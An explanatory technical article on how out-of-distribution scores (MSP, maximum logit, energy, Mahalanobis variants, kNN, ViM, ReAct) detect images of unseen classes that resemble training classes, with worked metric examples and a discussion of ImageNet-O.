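# How well out-of-distribution scores detect images of unseen classes that resemble the training classes

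## The detection task and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognising that an image shows none of the classes a classifier was trained on. Most methods leave the trained classifier unchanged and compute a score from its outputs or internal activity. The score should be high for familiar classes and low for unfamiliar ones. Many scores do this well when the unfamiliar object looks nothing like the training images. Detection is harder when the object closely resembles them, as when a classifier trained on triceratops is shown a T-Rex. Published results on this harder case range from roughly chance level to fairly good, depending heavily on the classifier and the test images.

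### What a classifier does with an unlisted object

An image classifier learns from labelled examples to sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. For each picture, it outputs one probability per listed class, and these add up to one whatever the picture contains. The list has no entry for "something else", so every picture is assigned a listed class, and an unlisted object is often assigned a related one. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) describes a photograph of two blue-cheeked butterflyfish, a class missing from the standard ImageNet list. The photograph's official label is "coral reef", which describes the background. The classifier labelled it "rock beauty", a different reef fish.

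*In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) notes that deep classifiers are known for very confident predictions on inputs unrelated to their task, so low confidence does not reliably flag a wrong label. A system that detected such inputs could ask a person, move to a safe state or decline to answer. According to *Open-Set Recognition of Novel Species in Biodiversity Monitoring* (2025), ecologists very often train recognition models on a regional checklist, so an invasive species, or one that has moved with the climate, falls outside the list even if biologists elsewhere have documented it thoroughly. A model that cannot reject the image labels it as a resident species.

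A known class is one on the classifier's list of classes, and its images are in-distribution. Any other class is novel, and its images are out-of-distribution (OOD). A class missing from the list counts as novel even if the network saw hundreds of pictures of it during earlier training on a larger collection.

Some papers call this task "open-set recognition". *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of about 40 methods, treats open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection as having essentially the same goal, though open-set papers also ask for high accuracy on the known classes. Researchers disagree more deeply about what a detector should reject. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) calls the task "notoriously ill-defined", because earlier work looked for new classes (semantic shift), while some later work also wants detectors to flag familiar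 classes that look unusual (covariate shift). For the triceratops classifier, a T-Rex is a semantic shift and a pencil sketch of a triceratops is a covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues favor the narrower task, because a person sorting dogs from cars would not mark a blurry dog as unknown.

### From image to decision

A classifier has two parts. The backbone turns an image *x* into a vector of numbers **h**, the features, typically several hundred to a few thousand of them. A last linear layer then turns the features into logits, one raw number per known class:

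**o** = **W**ᵀ**h** + **b**

where **W** and **b** are weights that the network learned in training. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities, *pᵢ* = exp(*oᵢ*) / Σ exp(*o_c*), with the sum running over all known classes.

A score *S*(*x*) can use any of these quantities. The baseline, maximum softmax probability (MSP), is the largest *pᵢ*. Logit-based scores use only **o** or the probabilities computed from it, and feature-based scores use **h** directly. A detector consists of a score, the trained classifier it is applied to, and a threshold τ. It accepts an image if *S*(*x*) ≥ τ and otherwise rejects it as novel. The definition includes the classifier because the same formula can work well on one backbone and badly on another.

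### ImageNet-1K, ImageNet-21K and what counts as novel

Most of the evidence on realistic photographs comes from ImageNet-1K, a set of 1,000 classes with about 1.2 million training images. The test images of known classes usually come from its 50,000 validation images. The images of novel classes often come from ImageNet-21K (called ImageNet-22K in some papers), a collection of about 21,000 classes that includes ImageNet-1K.

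A class outside the 1,000 in ImageNet-1K can still overlap with one of them. ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K both take their classes from WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a tree, and both mix broad classes with narrow ones. For example, ImageNet-21K has "bobwhite quail" where ImageNet-1K has "quail", so a picture of a bobwhite would count as novel even though it shows a known class. Other pictures belong to a novel class but have a known object in the background.

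Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore count an image as novel only if it contains no object of any known class. They also interpret the known classes broadly. Sumatran orangutans don't qualify as novel, because "orangutan" is a keyword for an ImageNet-1K class, even though the Latin name for that class refers to the Bornean species. When they inspected 400 random images from each of the popular test sets, they found that 20% to 53% of the images in the sets built from ImageNet-21K had objects from known classes. A good detector correctly accepts these images, but the test counts each acceptance as an error. Their own test set, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), has 5,879 images in 64 novel classes, and they checked every image by hand.

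The known-class half of the test also contains mislabeled images, on a smaller scale. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) confirmed 655 ImageNet-1K validation images, a little over 1% of the set, whose real subject belongs to none of the 1,000 classes, and made them into a test set of novel images.

### Near and far, by meaning or by difficulty

Novel classes that resemble known ones in meaning and appearance are called near-distribution, or near-OOD, and the rest are called far-OOD. The usual example uses three datasets of very small images. For a classifier of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, which include mammals, fish, flowers, household devices and vehicles, photographs of house-number digits are far-OOD, while images from CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include automobile, cat and frog, are near-OOD. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits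 of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reported that the best earlier methods ranked a known image above a novel one about 99% of the time when the novel images were digits and about 85% when they came from CIFAR-10.

People also make mistakes on the near task. Fort and colleagues tried it themselves and estimated human performance at 96% on the same measure, in a version where they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They don't present this as the best a person could do.

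Triceratops and T-Rex are a near pair within ImageNet, and they appear in much the same settings, such as museum halls, toy boxes and paintings of swamps. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) selected triceratops as one of the 200 classes for ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult test set. For a classifier trained on triceratops images, a close-up of woven cloth would be a far example.

The definitions so far base "near" on meaning. Zhang and colleagues do the same for CIFAR, but they judged a split by label meaning too ambiguous for ImageNet, because almost anything is related to one of its 1,000 varied classes. They instead grouped candidate test sets by how well detectors performed on them. NINCO and SSB-hard (49,000 images from 980 ImageNet-21K classes) went into the near group, while iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, on which detectors did better, went into the far group.

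The ImageNet half of OpenOOD v1.5 is partly circular as evidence that near classes are hard, because its datasets were placed in the near group after detectors did badly on them. It is not entirely circular, since the classes in SSB-hard were chosen by meaning, using their distance from known classes in the WordNet tree. NINCO is more mixed, with fur seals that look like sea lions but also fireworks and staplers.

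The same benchmark also shows that the two definitions can disagree. On CIFAR-100, where Zhang and colleagues group classes by meaning, MSP on a small network ranked known images above novel ones 80.3% of the time for the near group and 77.8% for the far group, so the supposedly harder near group was slightly easier. This problem affects claims that compare near with far groups, but mostly not comparisons between scores on one fixed test set. Claims about near and far are most reliable when someone chose the classes by meaning before running any detector.

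### Three measures on one set of scores

Take an invented detector that scores 20 known images and 5 novel ones.

| Group | Scores, highest first |
|---|---|
| Known (20) | 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 |
| Novel (5) | 0.89, 0.65, 0.55, 0.40, 0.20 |

**AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the chance that a random known image scores above a random novel one, with ties counting half. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold. The CIFAR percentages above are AUROCs. In this example, the 20 known images and 5 novel images form 100 pairs. Ten known images score above the novel image at 0.89, and 17, 18, 19 and 20 score above the other four. The known image therefore scores higher in 84 pairs, so the AUROC is 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

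**FPR@95** is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%, and lower values are better. In this example, accepting every image that scores 0.50 or higher lets through 19 of the 20 known images, which is 95%. It also lets through three of the five novel images, so the FPR@95 is 60%.

This detector has an AUROC of 84% but accepts most of the unseen-class images it should reject. AUROC averages over all pairs of one known and one unseen-class image, while FPR@95 depends on how low the lowest-scoring known images fall, because they set the threshold. The two measures also differ in this way for real detectors. Rozumnyi and colleagues ran 21 scores on one strong classifier and took the best result on each measure. Two of their test sets had similar AUROCs, 84.2% and 83.3%, but their FPR@95 values were 65.0% and 48.2%.

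**AUPR** is the area under the precision-recall curve. To trace the curve, we flag images as novel one at a time, starting from the lowest score. At each step, precision is the share of flagged images that really are novel, and recall is the share of all novel images flagged so far. The five novel images are at positions 1, 3, 5, 7 and 15, where precision is 1/1, 2/3, 3/5, 4/7 and 5/15. Averaging these five fractions, a standard way to compute the area, gives 63%.

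The guessing level for AUPR is the share of novel images in the test, here 5 in 25, or 20%, so it changes with the make-up of the test set. OpenOOD v1.5 uses 45,000 known ImageNet images. Guessing would give an AUPR of about 52% when these are tested with the 49,000 images of SSB-hard, and about 12% with the 5,879 images of NINCO. An AUPR of 55% would therefore be only slightly better than guessing on SSB-hard but far better on NINCO.

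### Which group counts as positive

Papers differ on which group of images counts as positive, and this changes what "true positive" and "false positive" mean. Zhang and colleagues treat novel images as positive, so their FPR@95 is the share of known images wrongly rejected when the threshold catches 95% of the novel ones. Their score is also reversed, rising as an image looks less familiar. Bitterwolf and colleagues and Rozumnyi and colleagues set the threshold on known images, as in the calculation above, and report the share of novel images wrongly accepted.

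The two conventions produce different results on the invented scores. To detect at least 95% of the five novel images, the detector must detect all five, including the one that scores 0.89, and it then rejects 10 of the 20 known images.

| Measure | Known images positive | Novel images positive |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 84% | 84% |
| FPR@95 | 60% (novel images accepted) | 50% (known images rejected) |
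| AUPR | 96% (guessing: 80%) | 63% (guessing: 20%) |

OpenOOD v1.5 and the NINCO paper use different but valid definitions of FPR@95, so their figures may not be comparable even when the classifier, score and test images all match. Fixing the threshold on known images is closer to what an operator can do, since the operator has known images but can't collect novel ones in advance. AUROC is the safest figure to compare across papers because it stays the same when the known and novel groups are swapped and the score is reversed.

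AUPR is the hardest metric to compare across studies. Bitterwolf and colleagues report two variants of it. For MSP on a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, the variants average 95.5% and 44.8% from the same scores on the same images.

Papers also average their results differently. On NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues compute each measure for every novel class and then take the mean, so a clam class with 31 images counts as much as a salamander class with 176. Zhang and colleagues average over whole test sets, so NINCO counts as much as SSB-hard, which is more than eight times its size.

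FPR@95 is noisier for small classes. With the threshold fixed on known images, it is a simple proportion, and Rozumnyi and colleagues point out that its standard error is then at most 1/(2√*n*) for *n* novel images. This bound is just under 2 percentage points for their 655 images and 5 points for a typical NINCO class of 100 images, so a gap of a few points between two detectors on a single species may be due to chance.

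## How each score works and what it should miss

These scores don't change the trained network, so they can distinguish a T-Rex from a triceratops only if the network's features already differ between the two. Some also use statistics from the training images.

### Scores that need only the logits

The formula for the baseline, MSP, is

*S*(*x*) = maxᵢ *pᵢ*

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) requires no data beyond the classifier's output. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed it because classifiers tend to give a higher top probability to images they classify correctly than to images they misclassify or have no class for. They didn't trust the probability itself as a measure of confidence, because the softmax uses the exponential function, which turns a small lead in the logits into a large lead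 in probability. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. MSP can still detect the noise if real digits get even higher probabilities, because detection depends only on how the images rank.

A long class list causes a different problem. A known image may get a low top probability because two listed classes look alike, even though the image itself is perfectly familiar. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, therefore skipped the softmax and used the maximum logit:

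*S*(*x*) = maxᵢ *oᵢ*

A similar class takes probability away from the leading class, but it doesn't lower the leading class's logit.

The energy score uses all the logits:

*S*(*x*) = log Σᵢ exp(*oᵢ*)

where log is the natural logarithm. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define "energy" with the opposite sign, so in their paper a familiar image has low energy. The score is a smoothed version of the maximum logit. It is never below the largest logit and never more than log *K* above it for *K* classes, which is 6.9 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K.

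Here is how the three scores treat three invented images in a three-class problem.

| Image | Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, clear | (10, 4, 2) | 0.997 | 10 | 10.00 |
| Novel | (7, 1, 0) | 0.997 | 7 | 7.00 |
| Known, torn between two classes | (7, 7, 0) | 0.500 | 7 | 7.69 |

For the clear known image, the exponentials are 22,026, 55 and 7, which add up to 22,088. Dividing 22,026 by this total gives an MSP of 0.997, and the logarithm of the total is 10.00.

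MSP depends only on the gaps between logits. The top logit leads by 6 and 8 in the clear known image and by 6 and 7 in the novel one, so their MSPs are almost equal. Any MSP threshold low enough to accept the torn image also accepts the novel one. Maximum logit separates the novel image from the clear known one but gives the novel and torn images the same score. Energy scores both known images above the novel one, because the torn image's two equal top logits add log 2, or 0.69, to its score.

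Liu and colleagues give a real pair with the same pattern, though it is a far pair. Their classifier of the ten CIFAR-10 classes gave a CIFAR-10 image a top probability of 1.0 and a house-number photograph 0.99, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. They also show why MSP loses the difference:

log MSP = maximum logit − energy

If known images tend to have both a higher maximum logit and a higher energy score, the subtraction cancels much of what distinguishes them.

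The invented example favors energy by design. Suppose instead that (7, 1, 0) is a faint but unambiguous known image and (7, 7, 0) is a novel animal that resembles two of the training classes. Then MSP ranks the pair correctly and energy ranks it backwards. The choice between them depends partly on whether images that fit several classes about equally well are mostly known or mostly novel, and unseen classes close to the training classes could plausibly produce many novel images of this kind.

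*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that novel images tend to have a lower top logit and higher logits for the remaining classes. The lower top logit reduces the energy score, as it should, but the higher remaining logits increase it. The paper instead scores each image by the average gap between the top logit and the others. For the images in the table, this gap is 7, 6.5 and 3.5, so the torn known image scores lowest, as it does with MSP.

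These scores can't distinguish a novel image whose logits are (10, 4, 2) from the clear known image, which has the same logits. Both images have an MSP of 0.997, a maximum logit of 10 and an energy of 10.00. Any other score computed only from the logits would also be equal for the two images.

### Why known images should have high energy scores

Liu and colleagues base their expectation on the training loss. For an image whose correct class is *y*, the usual loss is −*o_y* + log Σᵢ exp(*oᵢ*). A training step on that image raises the correct class's logit, *o_y*, and lowers the others. Once exp(*o_y*) makes up most of the sum, raising *o_y* also raises the energy score. They also interpret the score as a measure of how likely an image is under the training distribution.

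The loss doesn't guarantee that interpretation. Adding the same constant to all of an image's logits changes neither its probabilities nor its loss. The logits (7, 1, 0) and (10, 4, 3) produce identical probabilities, but their energy scores are 7.00 and 10.00. The loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits that the network learns, and nothing in the loss pushes that level down for images of absent classes. Training on triceratops pictures may well raise the triceratops logit for T-Rex pictures, to the extent that the two share features.

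*TriScore* (2026) identifies another weakness in the level of the logits, which is that some classes get systematically larger logits than others even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. The energy score therefore partly reflects which class the image resembles. The paper corrects for this by subtracting each class's average logit on known images before computing the energy. This makes an image of an unseen class less likely to pass as known just because it resembles a high-logit class, but it can't separate two images with the same logits.

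### Distance from the class means

The Mahalanobis score starts from the features. For each class *i*, we average the features of its training images to get a mean **μ**ᵢ. We then measure how features vary around their own class means and pool this over all classes in one covariance matrix **V**. The squared distance from an image to class *i*, and the score, are

*Dᵢ*(**h**) = (**h** − **μ**ᵢ)ᵀ **V**⁻¹ (**h** − **μ**ᵢ)

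*S*(*x*) = −minᵢ *Dᵢ*(**h**)

The calculation requires the labelled training images, but the detector then stores only the means and the matrix. For ResNet-50, with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, that is about 6 million numbers.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee et al., 2018) introduced the score with two additions: a small change to each test image that raises its score, and a weighted combination of scores from several layers of the network. Most later work uses only the features just before the logits.

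Their justification starts from an assumption about the features. Suppose each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share the covariance **V**. Expanding the distance gives

*Dᵢ*(**h**) = **h**ᵀ**V**⁻¹**h** − 2**μ**ᵢᵀ**V**⁻¹**h** + **μ**ᵢᵀ**V**⁻¹**μ**ᵢ

The term **h**ᵀ**V**⁻¹**h** is the same for every class, so it cancels when we compare classes. The remaining terms are linear in **h**, like the logits of a softmax classifier. The Mahalanobis score keeps **h**ᵀ**V**⁻¹**h**, so it can be low for an image far from every class even when the classifier assigns one class a high probability.

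Gaussian features with a shared covariance imply a softmax classifier, but the converse doesn't hold. Lee and colleagues claim only that the features "might" follow such a distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) tested learned features for normality and rejected the assumption for each class.

Dividing by the covariance makes the distance depend on direction. Take two points that both lie 2 units from a class mean. One deviates along a direction in which the class has variance 4, the other along a direction with variance 0.25. With independent directions, the squared distances are

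2² / 4 = 1 and 2² / 0.25 = 16

The Euclidean distance is 2 in both cases, but 2 units is one standard deviation along the wide direction and four along the narrow one. Known images therefore often vary by that much along the wide direction and very rarely along the narrow one.

### Relative Mahalanobis

In practice, the distance adds up hundreds or thousands of such terms, one per direction. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) breaks down this sum for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the novel ones. Along the 120 directions with the largest variance, the novel images were clearly farther out than the CIFAR-100 images. Along the remaining directions, the average distance was about the same for both groups, and these directions made up so much of the total that they obscured the difference.

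Their fix measures a second distance, *D*₀, from the mean of the whole training set, using the covariance of all its features without regard to class. The relative Mahalanobis score is

*S*(*x*) = −minᵢ [*Dᵢ*(**h**) − *D*₀(**h**)]

It needs the same data as the plain score. For Gaussian features, the term in brackets compares how well the image fits one class with how well it fits the training set as a whole.

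The wide direction has variance 4 inside each class. If its variance across the whole training set is also 4, the classes all have the same mean along it, so it carries no information about which class an image belongs to. A point 2 units from that mean then has a class distance and an overall distance of 1, and the difference is 0. At 6 units, both distances are 9 and the difference is still 0.

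Now suppose the narrow direction separates two equally common classes, with means at −2 and +2. The overall variance is then 0.25 + 4 = 4.25. A novel point at +4 is 2 units from the nearer mean and 4 units from the overall mean, so subtracting the overall term (4²/4.25) only reduces the contribution from 2²/0.25 = 16 to about 12.2.

Ren and colleagues simulated the effect with 1,024 independent directions, only one of which separated the classes. Along that direction, the two known classes had means at −1 and +1 and the novel ones at −3 and +3. The standard deviation was 0.25 everywhere. A novel image is about eight standard deviations from the nearest known mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. But the random total added by the other 1,023 directions has a standard deviation of about 45. Plain Mahalanobis reached an AUROC of 83%, and relative Mahalanobis reached 100%.

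The simulation places the novel classes well outside the known ones along the direction that matters. If the novel classes were also at −1 and +1, removing the noise would leave nothing to detect. The subtraction can also remove useful signal. If the narrow direction had variance 0.25 both within classes and overall, a deviation of 2 units would add 16 to the plain distance and 16 − 16 = 0 to the relative one. If T-Rexes differed from triceratops only along that direction, plain Mahalanobis might reject them, but relative Mahalanobis could not.

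### Scores that ignore the length of the feature vector

Gaussian feature vectors with a thousand dimensions should have nearly constant length, because large and small deviations average out across the dimensions. Müller and Hein (2025) tested this in *Mahalanobis++* on SwinV2-B, a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a grid of patches) with 1,024 features. The lengths varied far more than the fitted Gaussians predicted, both within and between classes.

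This variation distorts the Mahalanobis score. As a feature vector grows, its distance from any class mean eventually grows with the square of its length. As it shrinks toward zero, the distance only approaches the fixed value **μ**ᵢᵀ**V**⁻¹**μ**ᵢ. Known images with long features can therefore have very large distances, and a threshold that accepts 95% of known images has to be loose enough to include most of them. That threshold easily accepts novel images with short features. Müller and Hein confirmed the role of length by rescaling the features of novel images. Lengthening the vectors made the images easier to detect, while shortening them made detection harder. A completely black image can also be accepted because it produces little activity in the network and hence a short feature vector.

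Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length,

**z** = **h** / ‖**h**‖

and then estimates the means and covariance, and computes the distance, from **z** instead of **h**. The data requirements don't change. To check the assumption of a shared covariance, they measured how much the variance of individual classes departed from the pooled one. The departure fell from 0.26 to 0.12 on SwinV2-B. On a vision transformer from another training recipe it was 0.05 both before and after, so rescaling repairs a fault that only some backbones have.

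The nearest-neighbour score (kNN) uses the same rescaled features but no class means. Sun and colleagues store **z** for the training images, sort them by Euclidean distance from the test image, and take the *k*-th:

*S*(*x*) = −‖**z** − **z**₍ₖ₎‖

The method doesn't require labels or assume a shape for the clusters, but it has to store the features of the training images. For ImageNet-1K, that means about 1.2 million images with 2,048 features each, or some 2.5 billion numbers. A random 1% of the images can replace the full set if *k* shrinks in proportion. Sun and colleagues used *k* = 1,000 for the full training set and 10 for the sample.

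Sun and colleagues rescale each feature vector to length 1 so that distance depends only on direction. Before rescaling, the vectors (10, 0) and (14, 0) are 4 units apart even though they point the same way, while the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are only 1.41 apart. After rescaling, the distances are 0 and 1.41. In their ImageNet network, known images had longer features than novel ones, so without rescaling the known images could be farther from one another than a novel image was from them.

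Class-mean cosine is simpler still. It measures the angle between an image's features and each class mean:

*S*(*x*) = maxᵢ **h**·**μ**ᵢ / (‖**h**‖ ‖**μ**ᵢ‖)

It needs labelled training images to compute the class means, but no covariance matrix. Bitterwolf and colleagues also use a relative version, which passes the cosines for all classes through a softmax and takes the largest result. The relative version shares a weakness with MSP, because it scores a known image close to two class means lower than one close to a single mean. The plain version treats all directions alike, so it can't distinguish 1 from 16 in the example above.

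Rescaling also discards the length of **h**. Apart from the bias **b**, logits grow in proportion to that length, so maximum logit and energy benefit if novel images have shorter features. Mahalanobis++, kNN and cosine can't use that difference. Müller and Hein argue that novel images don't always have shorter features, so ignoring length may help on one backbone and hurt on another.

### Directions that never reach the logits

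The last layer turns 2,048 ResNet-50 features into 1,000 logits, so at least 1,048 independent directions in feature space have no effect on any logit. An image can move along them as far as it likes without changing its MSP or energy score. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, designed their score to recover such information. (A backbone with fewer features than classes, like some vision transformers, may have no such directions, though the energy score still compresses all the logits into one number.)

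ViM first shifts the origin of feature space so that the bias **b** disappears from the logits. It then finds the principal subspace, the set of directions that best accounts for the training features. Wang and colleagues kept 1,000 directions when the backbone had more than 1,500 features and 512 otherwise. The residual **r** is the part of an image's feature vector outside this subspace. Images of the training classes should have small residuals, because the subspace was fitted to images like them.

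The length of **r** becomes the logit of an imaginary extra class, after multiplication by a constant α that makes the average residual of training images match their average top logit. Wang and colleagues take the softmax probability of the extra class as a measure of novelty. With the sign reversed to match the other scores, this gives the same ranking as

*S*(*x*) = log Σᵢ exp(*oᵢ*) − α‖**r**‖

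ViM is the energy score minus a penalty for features that training images rarely produce. It requires features from training images (200,000 images in the ViM paper) and the last layer's weights, but no class labels.

ViM can separate two images with identical logits if their residuals differ. Suppose the average top logit is 10, so an average residual lowers the score by 10. The clear known image, with logits (10, 4, 2) and an average residual, scores 10.00 − 10 = 0.00. A novel image with the same logits but a residual 1.5 times as large scores 10.00 − 15 = −5.00. If the novel image also has an average residual, it scores 0.00 and the detector accepts it.

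Wang and colleagues acknowledge this limit. On BiT, the convolutional network they studied most closely, the average residual was 8.16 for the texture photographs in Textures but 4.65 for the plants and animals in iNaturalist. ViM also gained less on iNaturalist. They add that the quality of the original network's features limits how well the score can perform.

ViM's residual uses the directions along which training features barely vary, whereas relative Mahalanobis tends to cancel those directions because class means usually can't differ much along them. Which score works better on near classes depends on which directions separate an unseen class from the training classes it resembles, such as a T-Rex from a triceratops, and that can't be determined from either formula.

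Activation-reshaping scores change the features before computing the logits. ReAct caps each feature at a fixed value *c*, replacing *hⱼ* with min(*hⱼ*, *c*), and then computes the energy score. The cap is meant to limit the excessively high values that novel images can produce in a few features, which inflate their logits. With *c* = 2, the features (1, 1, 6) become (1, 1, 2), while (1, 2, 1) stays the same. The original recommendation was to set *c* at the 90th percentile of activations on known images, but Wang and colleagues used the 99th. Rozumnyi and colleagues group ASH and SCALE with ReAct because they also modify the activations and then apply an energy-type score. These methods should miss a T-Rex whose feature values are all normal for a triceratops, because it has no unusual values for them to correct.

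### When a novel class lies inside a known cluster

Once the network and training images are fixed, every score above is a function of **h**, including the logit-based ones. If T-Rex features had exactly the same distribution as triceratops features, any score computed from **h** would also have the same distribution for both. The detector would then accept T-Rexes as often as triceratops, which is about 95% of the time at the usual threshold if triceratops is a typical class.

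AUROC could differ from 50% in that case, because the test compares T-Rexes with known images of all classes. It would be below 50% if triceratops images score higher than most known images, and above 50% if they score lower.

T-Rex images are more likely to fill only part of the triceratops cluster, or to lie near its edge. Different scores would then miss different T-Rex images.

| Score | A novel image inside the cluster passes if | It may still fail if |
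|---|---|---|
| MSP | one known class leads clearly | it lies near the boundary with another known class |
| Maximum logit, energy | its logits are as high as those of known images | the shared features are present but weak |
| Mahalanobis | its deviation is small next to the combined variation in all directions | it deviates by many standard deviations in some direction |
| Relative Mahalanobis | it deviates only along directions that don't separate known classes | it deviates along directions that do |
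| Mahalanobis++ | its features point in a typical direction, whatever their length | they point in a direction that is rare for the class |
| Class-mean cosine | its angle to the class mean is small | the angle is larger than for most known images |
| kNN | at least *k* training images are close | it lies in a sparsely filled region |
| ViM | its logits and residual are both ordinary | its residual is unusually large |

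With 1,024 independent Gaussian features, the squared Mahalanobis distance of a known image from its class mean averages 1,024, with a standard deviation of about 45. A shift of δ standard deviations in one direction adds δ² on average, so the shift must reach almost 7 standard deviations to add 45. A T-Rex could therefore have one feature that is very rare in triceratops and still have an ordinary squared distance.

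A novel class can also score higher than the known ones. Suppose T-Rex features are centered on the triceratops mean but have half the variance in every direction. Their squared distances would be around 512, compared with about 1,024 for known images, and the spread within each group would be far smaller than that gap. The Mahalanobis score would rank practically every T-Rex above every known image, for an AUROC near 0%. Real features won't fit this pattern exactly, but an AUROC below 50% on near classes doesn't by itself indicate a calculation error.

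kNN should have an advantage when a class has several clusters. Imagine that half of the 1,200 triceratops training images show museum skeletons and half show toys, in two tight groups 0.8 apart in feature space. The class mean lies in the empty region between them. A novel image there would get an excellent score from class-mean cosine, and probably from Mahalanobis too.

Whether kNN detects the image depends on *k*. With *k* = 100, a toy's hundredth neighbour is another toy close by, while the novel image's is about 0.4 away, so kNN correctly gives the novel image the lower score. With *k* = 1,000, a toy's thousandth neighbour is a skeleton about 0.8 away, because the toy group has fewer than 1,000 images (assuming no other class is nearby). The novel image's thousandth neighbour is still only about 0.4 away, so kNN ranks it above the known images. Sun and colleagues selected *k* = 1,000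 for ImageNet and found that it worked best on their own, mostly broader, test sets, but it could miss gaps inside a class.

Even if a hundred T-Rex photographs formed a tight group inside the triceratops cluster, none of these scores would reflect it, because the detector scores each image separately and compares it only with known images. Sun and colleagues prove that their kNN rule matches an optimal detector, but only under a model in which novel features appear where known features are rare and are equally likely anywhere in that region. The proof therefore doesn't cover a novel class in the middle of a known cluster.

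### Whether training discards the difference

Such overlap may occur because training discards distinctions the class list doesn't require. A classifier with triceratops on its list and no other large dinosaur can recognise triceratops by scaly skin, a heavy body and a museum hall. Learning how a triceratops skull differs from a T-Rex skull wouldn't help it separate the listed classes, so the two animals may end up with the same features.

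The training loss supports a weaker version of this argument. The gap between the logits of classes *i* and *j* depends on (**w**ᵢ − **w**ⱼ)·**h**, where **w**ᵢ and **w**ⱼ are their weights in the last layer. Variation within a class along these directions can shrink the lead of the correct logit and raise the loss, so the loss can push training to reduce it. Variation that leaves all the logit gaps unchanged doesn't affect the loss. The loss therefore doesn't push the network to create a skull-shape feature there, but it doesn't directly push the network to remove one either. Such a feature may survive because it came from earlier training, or because the network uses it to separate other pairs of known classes.

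Ren and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that distinctions do disappear. They took networks already trained on large collections and trained them further on the known classes, a step called fine-tuning. On a vision transformer, plain Mahalanobis improved greatly and no longer lagged behind relative Mahalanobis. They suggest that fine-tuning deleted features that didn't help separate the classes. But they inferred this from the detection scores without examining the features, and they mention that fine-tuning may have improved the features in some other way. For BiT, their published CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 figures are identical before and after fine-tuning, which may be a copying error, so that comparison adds little.

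Even if they are right, deleting variation could help or hurt the detection of near classes. It helped in their experiment because the deleted variation was irrelevant and had been hiding the differences that mattered. But it would make T-Rexes impossible to detect if it removed the only feature separating them from triceratops.

There is also evidence that features retain more information than a network needs to separate its training classes. Lee and colleagues expected features learned on known classes to characterise new ones. They added new classes to a trained network just by computing each class's mean feature and updating the shared covariance, and this worked better than the alternatives they tried, including retraining the last layer. The new classes must therefore have been at least partly separable in the existing features. Wang and colleagues' residuals also support this, since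 texture photographs differ from known images outside the principal subspace of the features. Neither result shows that features preserve the differences between two classes that look alike.

The Galápagos fur seal, a novel class tested by Bitterwolf and colleagues, is closer to the hard case. A strong Mahalanobis detector almost always accepted it, often because the images resembled sea lions. A classifier of the ImageNet-21K classes labelled 92% of the images "fur seal" and 6% "sea lion". The photographs therefore contain enough information to tell the two apart, and a network can learn to use it. But that classifier had been trained to label fur seals, while the detector's network had been fine-tuned on classes that didn't include them. The comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning erased the difference or the Mahalanobis score failed to use it.

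To test this directly, one would freeze the fine-tuned network, train a simple linear classifier on its features to separate fur seals from sea lions, and measure its accuracy on new images. Accuracy on the training images would prove little, because with a thousand features a linear classifier can separate a few hundred images by chance. If the classifier failed on new images, the distinction would be missing from the features or at least badly scrambled, and the practical remedy would be another backbone. If it succeeded, a better score might still not help, because the classifier learns the right direction from labelled fur seals, whereas a detector's directions have to be set without any fur seal images.

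The ranking of the scores on near classes also depends on facts that these formulas don't determine: where novel features fall relative to the known clusters, how widely each cluster spreads, whether novel images have shorter feature vectors or larger residuals, and how often known images are ambiguous between classes.

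## ImageNet-O and the near-chance results

ImageNet-O was the first test set of novel classes built specifically for ImageNet classifiers. It contains 2,000 images that one classifier had confidently mistaken for known classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the test set, reported near-chance detection for many networks. The way the images were chosen affects how much we can learn from these results about classes that resemble the training classes.

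### Choosing images that fool a ResNet-50

Earlier tests used novel images from unrelated collections of textures, scenes or synthetic blobs. Dan Hendrycks, Kevin Zhao and their co-authors objected that a detector could flag some of these from local image statistics alone. They wanted images that differed from the training images almost only in class, so they started with ImageNet-22K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet-1K.

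The team deleted the ImageNet-1K images, ran a ResNet-50 on the rest, and kept the images that it assigned to a known class with high confidence. Graduate students who had memorised the class lists then picked 2,000 clear images by hand. The team used 200 of the 1,000 ImageNet-1K classes as the known classes.

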